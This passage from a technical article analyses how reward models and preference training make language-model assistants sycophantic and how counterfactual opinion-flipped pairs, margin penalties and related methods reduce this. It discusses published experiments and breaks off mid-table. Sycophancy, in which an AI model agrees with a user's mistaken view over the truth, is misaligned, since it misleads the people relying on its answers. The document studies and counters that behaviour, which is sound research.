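The policy does not start from nothing. It starts from the base policy, which may already favour the user's suggestion. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with margin $M$, the closed-form optimum gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)}+\beta M.$$

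Training adds $\beta M$ to the log-odds of the correct answer. If the margin $M$ is the same for all users, the log-odds rise equally for all of them, so training preserves any initial difference in log-odds between users.

A base policy might answer "Canberra" 90% of the time when the user states no opinion, but only 30% of the time when the user suggests Sydney. Under an invariant reward with a margin of 1, these percentages change as follows.

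| $\beta M$ | User suggests Sydney | User states no opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 1 | 54% | 96% | 42 points |
| 3 | 90% | 99% | 10 points |
| 5 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 1.5 points |

At optimisation strength $\beta=1$, the assistant improves in both situations but remains clearly sycophantic. Stronger optimisation brings the percentages of correct answers closer together, because both approach 100%, but it also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit any other flaws in the reward. The invariant reward is still far better than the biased one, which at $b=1.5$ and $\beta=1$ would lower the share of correct answers from 30% to 21% for the user who suggests Sydney.

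*SWAY*'s sycophancy score measures this remaining dependence in the assistant. It divides how often a model gives an answer when the user nudges it towards that answer by how often it does so when nudged away, then takes the logarithm. A score of 0 means the nudge makes no difference, and with base-10 logarithms a score of 1 means a tenfold difference. If the example policy responds to a user who suggests Canberra as it does to one who states no opinion, its score is 0.48 before training and 0.25 afterwards at $\beta=1$, even though the reward is perfectly invariant.

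These calculations treat every prompt separately. A real policy shares its parameters across prompts, so learning to resist one wrong suggestion may help it resist others, and the gap may shrink faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. But the starting point matters in practice, because the earlier finding was that three open model families acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, so their base policies were already sycophantic.

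One could design a reward to cancel the base policy's bias. In the example with $\beta=1$, the margin for the user who suggests Sydney would have to be about 4 instead of 1, which requires $b\approx-3$. That reward would be contrarian, with a margin of about −2 for users who are right. It would also cancel the bias only for this base policy at this optimisation strength. If it were used for best-of-N with a less sycophantic model, it would select a wrong answer whenever the user was right and any candidate disagreed.

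The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy then has an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become since training began. If the margin in this reward between two responses is the same under both user opinions, training has shifted the log-odds equally in both cases, and the starting model's preference for the user's suggestion remains.

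## Building prompt pairs that differ only in the user's opinion

To train a reward model towards equal margins, a developer needs preference pairs in which the user's opinion changes but the correct answer stays the same. Ordinary preference data rarely contains them because each question appears only with whatever opinion its author held. Nobody records which response would have won if the author had believed something else, so the developer has to write the versions of the question with other opinions.

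### From one question to three records

The developer starts from a question with a checkable answer, such as a sum, a fact from a reference work or an exam question with an answer key. The answer should not come from raters, because their choices may already favour agreeing with the user.

The developer then writes a correct and an incorrect response of similar length, tone and detail, so that the reward model cannot identify the correct one by its style. The incorrect response should give the wrong answer that the mistaken user will suggest. If the user suggested Melbourne and the responses were Canberra and Sydney, neither would agree with the user, and the comparison would provide no information about the agreement weight.

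Next, the developer writes three versions of the prompt, attaches the same two responses to each, and marks the correct response as preferred in all three. The records for the question about Australia's capital look like this.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response | Which response agrees with the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | "The capital is Canberra." | "The capital is Sydney." | neither |
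| "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Canberra." | "The capital is Canberra." | "The capital is Sydney." | the preferred one |
| "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." | "The capital is Canberra." | "The capital is Sydney." | the rejected one |

The response that agrees with the user wins one comparison and loses the other, so agreement no longer predicts the label. Including the version without an opinion makes it harder for the reward model to treat questions that contain an opinion as a separate task.

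The labels for all three versions come from the answer key. If the developer sent the flipped prompts to human raters instead, raters who favour agreement would change their choices to match the stated opinion, and the new records would reinforce the bias.

If the responses address the user's suggestion, the developer rewords them to fit each version of the prompt. The winning response then opens with "Yes" when the user suggests Canberra, and the losing response does when the user suggests Sydney, so an opening "Yes" doesn't predict the label.

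The last step is to filter out questions that the model cannot judge and edits that changed more than the opinion.

### Why each question needs both opinions

Training only on the cases where sycophancy does harm, in which the user is mistaken, can produce a reward model that penalises agreement with the user instead of one that rewards correctness. In the notation of the previous section, the correct response leads by $a-b$ when the user is wrong. A reward model with $a=3$ and $b=0$ has a margin of 3 on every such example and a loss of 0.05. A reward model with $a=0$ and $b=-3$ has the same margin and loss, but it marks down whatever capital the user suggests, whether or not it is correct.

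The difference between the two reward models appears on prompts where the user is right. The contrarian model has a loss of 3.05 on these prompts, which raises its average across right and wrong users to 1.55, far worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. The other model's loss stays at 0.05.

If only a few users in the data are right, the reward model still learns to penalize agreement with the user. Suppose it can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones only up to $a=1$, and 80% of the users are mistaken. The average loss is then lowest at $b\approx-0.97$, where the correct answer would lead by almost 2 points when the user is wrong but by only 0.03 when the user is right. With equal numbers of right and mistaken users, the loss is lowest at $b=0$.

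Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found a similar problem in classifiers of film reviews. They paid crowd workers to make positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, changing as little as possible. In the original reviews, words such as "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. The workers mostly left those words alone, so in the revised reviews the same words predicted the opposite verdict. A simple linear classifier trained only on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa.

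| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% |

Training on twice as many original reviews barely helped (last row), so extra data did not cause the improvement on revised reviews. Training only on revised reviews resembles training only on prompts where the user is mistaken, because in both cases the misleading cue remains but points the other way.

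The workers who edited the film reviews changed the sentiment, and therefore the label, but kept the misleading words, whereas an opinion flip changes the misleading cue and keeps the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that label-preserving edits stop a model from reacting to features that should not matter, while label-changing edits stop it from overlooking features that should.

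A reward model trained only on opinion flips could develop the second fault. The same response wins in all three Canberra records, so a reward model could rank them perfectly from the responses alone. To prevent this, a developer can keep "I think it's Sydney" and change "Australia" to "New South Wales", so that "The capital is Sydney" is correct and should win.

### Wei and colleagues' version for assistants

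This recipe is modeled on *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts where the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. Because they trained assistants, their results are only indirect evidence about what such data would do to a reward model.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" first measured how often models repeated the user's view on survey questions with no correct answer, about politics, philosophy and language research. The rate rose by 19.8% from the PaLM model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% from there to the one with 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which turns PaLM into Flan-PaLM, raised the rate by 26.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

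They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, by multiplying each true total by a random factor between 100,000 and a million. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of these. But models of every size tended to agree with a false sum when a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics agreed with it.

The training data came from labelled examples in 17 public language datasets, which together hold about 1.7 million examples and cover tasks including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and topic classification. Each example became a true or a false claim. For instance, a review labelled positive, such as "this movie is great", yields either the true claim that its sentiment is positive or the false claim that it is not.

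A fixed template then introduced a user with a random name, an age between 30 and 90, and two universities from a list of ten. The user agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The assistant had to choose between "Agree" and "Disagree", which appeared in random order, and the right choice depended only on whether the claim was true. This gave four equally likely combinations.

| Claim | User | Right choice | Does the right choice side with the user? |
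|---|---|---|---|
| true | agrees | "Agree" | yes |
| true | disagrees | "Agree" | no |
| false | agrees | "Disagree" | no |
| false | disagrees | "Disagree" | yes |

An assistant that always sides with the user, always contradicts the user, or always answers "Agree" gets half of these right.

The template gave each claim one random opinion and did not repeat the claim with the opposite one, so these prompts are not matched pairs. Across 100,000 prompts, random assignment balances the opinions to within a fraction of a percentage point, but small datasets can end up lopsided. The smallest of the 17 datasets would contribute about 14 prompts to such a sample, and a split of 10 to 4 or worse would occur by chance 18% of the time. Matched pairs balance the opinions exactly for every claim, but they need two prompts per claim.

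The team drew 100,000 prompts at random, deleted the text about the user, and asked each model to judge the claims alone. They then discarded the prompts whose claims that model had misjudged, so each model had its own training set. They mixed the remaining prompts with ordinary instruction-tuning data at a ratio of 5:1 and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

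Afterwards, the models matched the user's opinion on the survey questions 4.7 to 10.0% less often, although every question in the training data had a correct answer. The larger models rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model came to agree with every false sum.

Wei and colleagues also varied the data mixture and the number of training steps. On the false sums, a mixture with only 16% generated data had most of the effect on the larger models, but leaving out the instruction-tuning data did harm. On the survey questions, a larger share of generated data nearly always reduced sycophancy, but training past 1,000 steps slowly increased it again. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%, no more than another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning could cause.

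The false sums test only one of the four combinations in the table, a false claim that the user endorses. A model that rejected every claim or contradicted every user would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the models still agreed with correct sums, because in preliminary trials the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even when no user gave an opinion. The balanced training data is some indirect evidence that the larger models did not become contrarian, since contradicting every user would have failed on half of it.

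The fixed template is another limitation. Sycophancy fell most on the false sums and the survey of language researchers, whose prompts looked like the training prompts, and less on the philosophy and politics questions, which use a different format.

### Removing questions the model cannot judge

Wei and colleagues explain the filter with the claim "foo + bar = baz", which a model cannot verify. Over many such claims, the correct answer matches the user's opinion half the time, with no pattern that the model can detect, so the model may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion.

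Their experiments support this for larger models. Without the filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM model behaved erratically on false sums that the user endorsed, but its accuracy was close to perfect once every misjudged claim was removed. The smallest model agreed with the false sums with or without the filter.

The smallest model judged the bare claims barely better than chance, so most of the claims that passed its filter were lucky guesses. If a model with accuracy $p$ on two-option questions knows some answers and guesses the rest, lucky guesses make up $1-p$ of all its answers, and $(1-p)/p$ of the correct answers that the filter keeps. This share is 11% at an accuracy of 90%, 33% at 75%, and 82% at 55%.

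A stricter filter would ask the model about both the claim and its negation, and keep the claim only if the model accepts one and rejects the other. This would also catch models that say "Agree" to everything. Without this check, if a model agrees with 70% of claims regardless of their truth, the filter would keep 70% of the true claims but only 30% of the false ones, and training would then reward the habit of agreeing. Developers should therefore count true and false claims again after filtering. This imbalance can't fully explain why the smallest Flan-PaLM model failed, however, because that model also failed without the filter.

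The equivalent filter for a reward model has the model score both responses to the opinion-free prompt and keeps the question only if the correct response scores higher. Fein and colleagues chose the questions for their reward model tests this way. Requiring the correct response to score at least half a point higher, for example, would remove more of the questions the model got right by chance.

Matched pairs may make the filter less important. If a reward model cannot tell which response is correct, then $a=0$, and its average loss over the two opinions is lowest at $b=0$. A matched pair therefore discourages a bonus for agreement even when the model doesn't know the answer, which a single prompt with a random opinion does not do. But the average loss on that question cannot fall below 0.69 unless the reward model memorises the answer or uses accidental features of the text. Wei and colleagues'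 comparison does not test this prediction, because they used unmatched prompts and trained assistants rather than reward models.

However, the filter also removes questions the model cannot answer or gets wrong. Sycophancy may do the most damage on these questions, as with the hardest misconceptions in the tests of the Claude 2 reward model. Training on filtered pairs covers the easier questions, so the reward model has to generalise to the hard ones.

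### What should vary from pair to pair

If every pair uses "I think it's" followed by a city, the reward model may learn to ignore only that phrase. Joshi and He's findings on low diversity make this a serious worry. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the premise is that two children are eating pizza, and an editor makes a true statement about it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on many such edits may learn to rely only on verbs, and then miss an edit that changes "two children" to "three children".

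They tested this with training sets of 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. Classifiers trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of the same type, compared with 74.9% for classifiers trained on ordinary data. On edits that added or removed a negation, the classifiers trained on insertions scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for those trained on ordinary data. Using more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples raised accuracy on a different dataset. Adding more edits of the same types helped much less. Above roughly 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better than edited data.

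In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He also prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. If the edits change only some of the features that determine the label, the unedited ones seem irrelevant, so the model learns to ignore them. Under their assumptions, augmentation increases the error whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the true signal.

This result concerns edits that change the label, so it doesn't carry over directly to opinion flips. There is a close analogue, though. A message can convey an opinion through an explicit statement and through what the rest of the text implies. Let $s_1$ be $+1$ if the stated opinion is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong, and let $s_2$ do the same for the implied one. The margin is then

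$$M = a + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2.$$

Flipping only the stated opinion pushes $b_1$ towards zero but barely changes $b_2$. With $a=1$, $b_1=0$ and $b_2=1.5$, the reward model would pass any test based on stated opinions. But if a user wrote "I always tell visitors to the Opera House that they're in the capital" and then asked which city is the capital, "Sydney" would outscore "Canberra" by half a point.

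A varied dataset should therefore include implied views. The survey questions that Wei and colleagues used imply the user's view. As Yang and colleagues describe them, a user gives their background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the assistant supports. To flip an implied view, the developer has to change the background as well. In the example above, "the Opera House" could become "the Australian War Memorial", which is in Canberra.

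The user's confidence and claimed expertise should also vary across pairs but stay the same within each pair. The users in Wei and colleagues' training data were all professors with a doctorate in linguistics, so the data included no hesitant users or laypeople. If the users who suggest Sydney were always certain and those who suggest Canberra always hesitant, the reward model could learn to penalise agreement with confident people. Three levels of confidence, three of expertise and two positions for the opinion (before or after the question) give 18 combinations. The developer can draw one at random for each question and use it for both copies.

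Users also state opinions in reply to an answer. For one benchmark, Yang and colleagues had a language model write objections to the assistant's first answer in four escalating forms: simple disagreement, an appeal to the user's own authority, an argument, and a citation. A developer who turned such objections into training data would have to vary the first answer too. If the first answer is always right and the user always disputes it, a reward model can do well by favouring any response that sticks to the first answer. The developer also needs conversations where the assistant first says "Sydney" and the user corrects it, and others where the user accepts the first answer, whether right or wrong. The preferred final response is "Canberra" in all of them.

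Arguments and citations are harder to flip than bare opinions. If the user gives a bad argument that Sydney is Australia's capital, the flipped prompt must argue for Canberra. That argument will usually be better because Canberra is the capital, so the two prompts differ in the quality of their evidence as well as in the user's opinion.

Research on other tasks also favours variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) replaced minimal edits with looser rewrites that read more naturally. The rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on text like their training data and on other kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than edits written by people. *CORE* (2022), which uses retrieved text to guide its edits, reports gains even over datasets without labelling errors and attributes the gains to diversity.

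Adding more examples is a poor substitute for varying the edits. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021), varied edits made question-answering models more consistent, but adding three or more generated examples for each original sometimes reduced performance.

Rewriting a message loosely to flip the user's opinion is risky because other parts of the message may change too. A developer can get variety without this risk by rewriting the whole message first and then making two copies that differ only in the opinion.

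### Checking that the edit changed only the opinion

Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers three rules: the new label must apply, the text must stay coherent, and the worker must make no unnecessary changes. For an opinion flip, two rules replace the first. The user must now hold the opposite opinion, and the correct answer must stay the same. The edit can easily make the text incoherent. For example, if the message about the Opera House ended with "I think it's Canberra", the user would contradict themselves.

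Even careful human editors make mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2%. For their inference examples, separate workers checked the labels, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. *CORE* relied on a hand-checked sample of 100 examples per dataset. A sample of that size is enough to find common faults, but even if all 100 edits pass, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

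Reading individual edits does not reveal small differences that recur across the dataset. To look for these, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited words from the training reviews and trained classifiers on the rest. The remaining text was compatible with either sentiment, so one might expect about 50% accuracy. One neural classifier reached 60.2%, although the language model BERT stayed at chance. In another test, BERT told original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

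A developer can adapt the deletion test to opinion flips by removing the opinion from every prompt and training a classifier to predict from the remaining text whether the user was right. If the flips come from a template, the remaining texts in each pair are identical, so no classifier can do better than 50%. If they are written freely, accuracy above 50% means that the remaining text still indicates whether the user was right. For example, mistaken users may make more spelling errors, and the reward model could then learn to reward agreement only with users who spell well.

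Language models can write flips that sound more natural than a template, but their first attempts often fail. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested a method called iFlip on three open models. The model edits a text to change a classifier's prediction, and after each failed attempt it receives feedback and tries again until it succeeds. The table compares iFlip with a single request for a minimal edit, both using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. In this comparison, iFlip's feedback was the model's written comments on its own edit.

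| Text to edit | Success with a single request | Success with iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 92% | nearly 100% |
| news articles | 42% | 90% |
| premises in language inference | 40% | 57% |

Stopping at the first valid edit matters because further revision sometimes undid it. In the table, more than 40% of the inference premises had no valid edit even after repeated feedback, so a developer still has to discard failures.

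Wang, Wang and Feldhus measure how small an edit is by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and how fluent the edited text is by how well another language model predicts it. Neither measure can show that an opinion flip is valid. In a question about a country's capital, changing "Australia" to "Austria" removes only two letters and still reads well, but it changes the correct answer from Canberra to Vienna.

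The test for a successful edit also has to change, because iFlip searches for edits that change a label, whereas reversing the user's opinion must not change the correct answer. A developer could ask a separate language model what the user believes and what the correct answer is, then accept the edit if the belief has reversed and the correct answer is unchanged. The developer should not use the reward model for this check, because rewriting prompts until the reward changes would bias the dataset towards edits that change the score for any reason, including clumsy wording.

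## Training the reward model on the pairs

Developers can use the pairs in two ways. *Augmentation* adds them to the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. A *margin penalty* adds a term to the loss that grows when flipping the user's opinion changes how much higher the correct answer scores than the incorrect one. Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that trains a reward model on flipped user opinions in either way. Claims about the two methods therefore rest on analysis of the loss and on experiments with other kinds of edits.

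### Adding the pairs to the ordinary loss

Most preference data has no answer key, so a developer will usually keep the human labels and add new pairs. Suppose users in the human-labelled data are right half the time, and raters prefer the correct answer 90% of the time when the user is right and 60% when the user is wrong. To fit these choices, a reward model needs margins equal to their log-odds, 2.20 and 0.41. The weight on correctness is half the sum of the margins, $a=1.30$, and the weight on agreement is half their difference, $b=0.90$.

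Now the developer adds one truth-labelled pair for every human-labelled one. The correct answer wins all the new comparisons, so its share of wins rises to 95% when the user is right and 80% when the user is wrong. The fitted weight on correctness becomes $a=2.17$, much higher than before, but the weight on agreement only falls to $b=0.78$, so most of it remains.

More pairs of the same kind hardly change this. With $k$ truth-labelled pairs for each human-labelled one, the agreement weight is

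$$b=\tfrac12\log\frac{4\,(0.9+k)}{0.6+k}.$$

| New pairs per human-labelled pair | Correct answer wins, user right | Correct answer wins, user wrong | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 3.17 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 99% | 96% | 3.89 | 0.71 |

$b$ never falls below 0.69, however large $k$ gets. In the enlarged dataset, only the human raters chose wrong answers over right ones, and they did so four times as often when the user was wrong (40% against 10%). The new pairs outnumber those labels but do not remove them, so the four-to-one ratio remains and keeps the log-odds from becoming equal.

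Augmentation therefore reduces the agreement weight but does not eliminate it. This may be enough on questions like those in the training data, because the correct answer now scores well above the wrong one whatever the user believes. But on a harder question that the reward model can barely judge, correctness might earn only 0.5 points. An agreement weight of 0.71 would then still rank the wrong answer first when the user believes it.

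The calculation also assumes that one agreement weight applies to all the data. A real reward model may learn to recognise the generated pairs, for example by their template, and ignore the user's opinion only in those pairs. $b$ would then stay at 0.90 in real conversations. The varied wording recommended in the previous section is partly meant to prevent this.

Where an answer key exists, a developer can do better by replacing the raters' choices with the key's, so that no label favours a wrong answer. The developer can also add new pairs only for mistaken users. In the example, adding three such pairs for every human-labelled pair with a mistaken user would raise the correct answer's share from 60% to 90%, the same as for users who are right, and $b$ would be zero. But this works only if the developer knows how biased the raters are. If the raters had preferred the correct answer 75% of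 the time whatever the user believed, adding the same number of pairs would give $b=-0.80$, and the reward model would penalise agreement with the user.

### Penalising the difference between the margins

The margin penalty targets $b$ directly. Let $M_+$ and $M_-$ be the correct answer's margins when the user is right and when the user is wrong. The developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{BT}+\lambda\,(M_+-M_-)^2=\mathcal{L}_{BT}+4\lambda b^2,$$

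where $\mathcal{L}_{BT}$ is now the average Bradley–Terry loss per pair and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second form follows because $M_+=a+b$ and $M_-=a-b$, so their difference is $2b$. Each training step scores both responses under both versions of the prompt, computes the two margins from the four scores, and adds the squared difference to the loss. Shapira and colleagues also proposed a penalty on agreement, but theirs corrects a finished reward, whereas this one shapes the reward model during training.

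The developer can compute the penalty without knowing which response is correct, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both margins and leaves the squared difference between them unchanged. The penalty can therefore be applied to the human-labelled conversations. To do so, the developer takes a prompt in which a user states an opinion, writes a version with the opinion flipped, rewords any response that addresses the user, and compares the margins on the two prompts. Only the original prompt needs the raters' label.

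With the human labels from the example, $b$ falls from 0.90 without a penalty to 0.58 at $\lambda=0.01$, 0.15 at $\lambda=0.1$, and 0.02 at $\lambda=1$. The table compares a very strong penalty with augmentation at one new pair per human-labelled pair. Its last column gives the average loss on the original human labels, which measures how well each reward model still predicts the raters.

| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Margin, user right | Margin, user wrong | Loss on human labels |
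|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human labels only | 1.30 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| with augmentation | 2.17 | 0.78 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| with a strong penalty | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| with both | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.62 |

Augmentation and the penalty reduce fit to the raters by about the same amount. The penalty removes the agreement weight but teaches the reward model nothing about which answers are correct. Augmentation does teach it that, though without removing the agreement weight, and on these questions it gives the correct answer a larger lead than the penalty does when the user is wrong. If the base policy says "Sydney" 20% of the time to a user who suggests it, optimisation at $\beta=1$ lowers that share to 6% with augmentation, 8% with the penalty and 3% with both. On the obscure question where correctness earns only 0.5 points, the penalty does better than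 augmentation because the penalised reward model still ranks the correct answer first and the augmented one does not.

As training proceeds, truth-labelled pairs push $b$ down less, because the reward model gets better at predicting their labels. At $a=1.30$ and $b=0.90$, the slope of their loss with respect to $b$ is 0.15. If $a$ grows to 4 and $b$ stays the same, the slope falls to 0.018, because the correct answer already scores well above the wrong one for every user. The slope of the penalty is $8\lambda b$, whatever the value of $a$.

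A reward model can lower the penalty without learning to separate agreement from correctness, by shrinking all its margins. Halving every reward, for example, divides the penalty by four. The Bradley–Terry loss discourages this, but with a large $\lambda$ the reward model may still end up barely distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Developers therefore need to check accuracy as well as invariance when choosing $\lambda$.

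### A comparison on paraphrased responses

The closest experiment comparing the two methods on reward models uses paraphrases. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations with a quality score for each response. They trained one reward model on the original data, one with the paraphrases added and given the same scores as the originals, and one with a penalty on the squared difference between a response's reward and its paraphrase's reward. They tested all three on RewardBench, before and after applying up to 28 kinds of alteration that should not change which response is better, such as typos, extra quotation marks and a different format for mathematical answers.

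| Accuracy before → after alteration | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Altering the inputs reduced the penalised reward model's accuracy the least in every category, and it was the most accurate model on altered inputs in every category except safety. It was also the least accurate on the unaltered benchmark, so its smaller drop is partly due to its lower starting accuracy.

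The penalty had no clear advantage on paraphrases alone, the kind of edit used in training. Augmentation led to smaller drops there on safety (2.4 points against 3.9) and reasoning (4.9 against 5.5). The penalty did better mostly on edits absent from training. If this carried over to opinions, it would matter a great deal, since users express their views in more ways than a developer can write flipped examples for.

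Wu and colleagues' work may not carry over fully to opinion flips. They edited responses, whereas an opinion flip edits the prompt, and they report that paraphrasing prompts worked less well in preliminary experiments. Their penalty also requires equal scores, but equal margins would be enough for an opinion flip.

They also tested whether the penalised reward model was better than the ordinary one at choosing an assistant's answers. They used each model for best-of-64 sampling and, separately, fine-tuned an assistant on the selected answers. A language model judge preferred the results from the penalised model up to 59% of the time. They did not report this test for the augmented reward model.

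### Comparing groups when there are no exact pairs

Some methods avoid exact counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues argue that these are often hard to obtain, since it is difficult to shorten a 100-word response to 50 words without changing anything else. Their *causal reward model* groups the training responses by the irrelevant feature and penalises differences between the groups' rewards. Counterfactuals are easier to obtain for stated opinions, which a developer can usually flip by changing a few words, but the method could still help with conversations where a clean flip is impossible.

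The penalty uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big)^2.$$

Maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two groups' reward distributions, using the function in a class $\mathcal{F}$ of smooth functions whose average differs most between them. Comparing only the mean rewards would miss a difference in spread, for example, but some function in a rich enough class will detect it. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the discrepancies between all pairs of groups. For a continuous feature such as length, the groups are ranges of values.

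A penalty of zero means that the reward is statistically independent of the feature. An invariant reward model meets this condition if a developer assigns opinions to users at random. Every opinion group then has the same mix of questions and candidate answers, and the model gives each answer the same score in every group, so the distribution of scores is also the same.

However, matching distributions do not guarantee invariance. The earlier reward model, which favoured agreement on geography questions and penalised it equally on chemistry questions, can have the same distribution of scores for both kinds of user, which makes the discrepancy zero. A penalty on matched pairs would detect this because it compares the scores for the same question across the two kinds of user.

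Outside a randomised dataset, independence can be the wrong target. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and a reward model gives 1 point to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, regardless of the user's opinion. Responses that agree with the user are correct 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8, while responses that disagree average 0.2. If the penalty compares these two groups, it treats the difference as bias and pushes the reward model to value correctness less.

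Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty, and this problem affects only the *unconditional* one, which compares the groups across all responses. The *conditional* penalty compares them separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones. If the preferred responses in the example are the correct ones, they all score 1 whether or not they agree with the user. The conditional penalty is then zero, and the reward model can keep scoring correct answers higher.

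### Wang and colleagues' test with an agreeable phrase

In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, 80% of the preferred responses began with "Yes, you are right." They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the preferred responses, mixed with data from hh-rlhf. They then trained reward models with and without the penalty and used PPO to optimise the fine-tuned model against each one. For each test prompt, they sampled 50 responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase, averaged over three PPO runs.

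| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.67% |
| unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty made a large difference to this measure, but the measure exaggerates small changes because a prompt stops counting as soon as one of its 50 responses lacks the phrase. With the conditional penalty, the phrase could have appeared in between about 20% and 98% of all responses. The paper also describes the measure inconsistently, as the phrase appearing in *any* of the 50 responses in the text but in all 50 in the summary of results.

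The experiment also doesn't test opinion flips, because the user's suggestion was always correct. The phrase was true in every conversation, and dropping it did not make the assistant more accurate.

The same paper's results on reviews suggest that the conditional version can reduce accuracy. The researchers built training data in which a topic, such as comedy in film reviews, predicted a positive verdict. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias more than the unconditional one, but on film reviews that mentioned comedy it lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.4%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 89.5%. On restaurant and shoe reviews the conditional penalty raised accuracy, often by a lot, so its effect on accuracy seems to depend on the dataset. Wang and colleagues leave the question of how to future work.

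### Removing information about the phrase

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that the MMD penalty is too restrictive, because forcing groups to have the same distribution of rewards can erase real differences in quality. They describe the penalty as comparing preferred with rejected responses, which is not quite what Wang and colleagues do, but the criticism does apply to the unconditional version when the feature is correlated with quality.

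Their alternative, called DIR, penalises *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another and is zero only if the two are independent. For each preference pair, the method takes the reward model's internal representation of the preferred response, subtracts that of the rejected one, and gives the difference to a small classifier. The classifier tries to predict which of the two responses has the unwanted feature. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $c_i$ is the true answer and $q$ is the classifier's predicted probability, the estimated information in a batch of $B$ pairs is

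$$\hat I=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(c_i\mid d_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(c_j\mid d_i)\Big].$$

The first term is high when the classifier predicts the right answer for its own pair. The second is its average score against the answers for all pairs in the batch, so the estimate is near zero if the classifier cannot tell the pairs apart. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda\hat I$. (The loss as printed in the paper has the opposite sign on this term, which would add information about the feature. The stated aim requires the sign used here.)

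The penalty does not discourage the reward model from representing correctness, because the subtraction always runs from the preferred response to the rejected one. If the reward model represented only whether an answer was correct, the classifier would get the same input for every pair, whichever response had the feature, and could learn nothing from it.

To test DIR on sycophancy, Li and colleagues contaminated HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences covering many tasks and languages. They added "Yes, you are right." to 20%, 40% or 80% of the training data, and varied how often they added it to the preferred response. They measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to every rejected response. They compared DIR with ordinary training and with InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses a reward model's internal representation without targeting any particular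 feature. The results at 80% contamination follow.

| How often the preferred response had the phrase | Ordinary: clean → phrase added | InfoRM: clean → phrase added | DIR: clean → phrase added |
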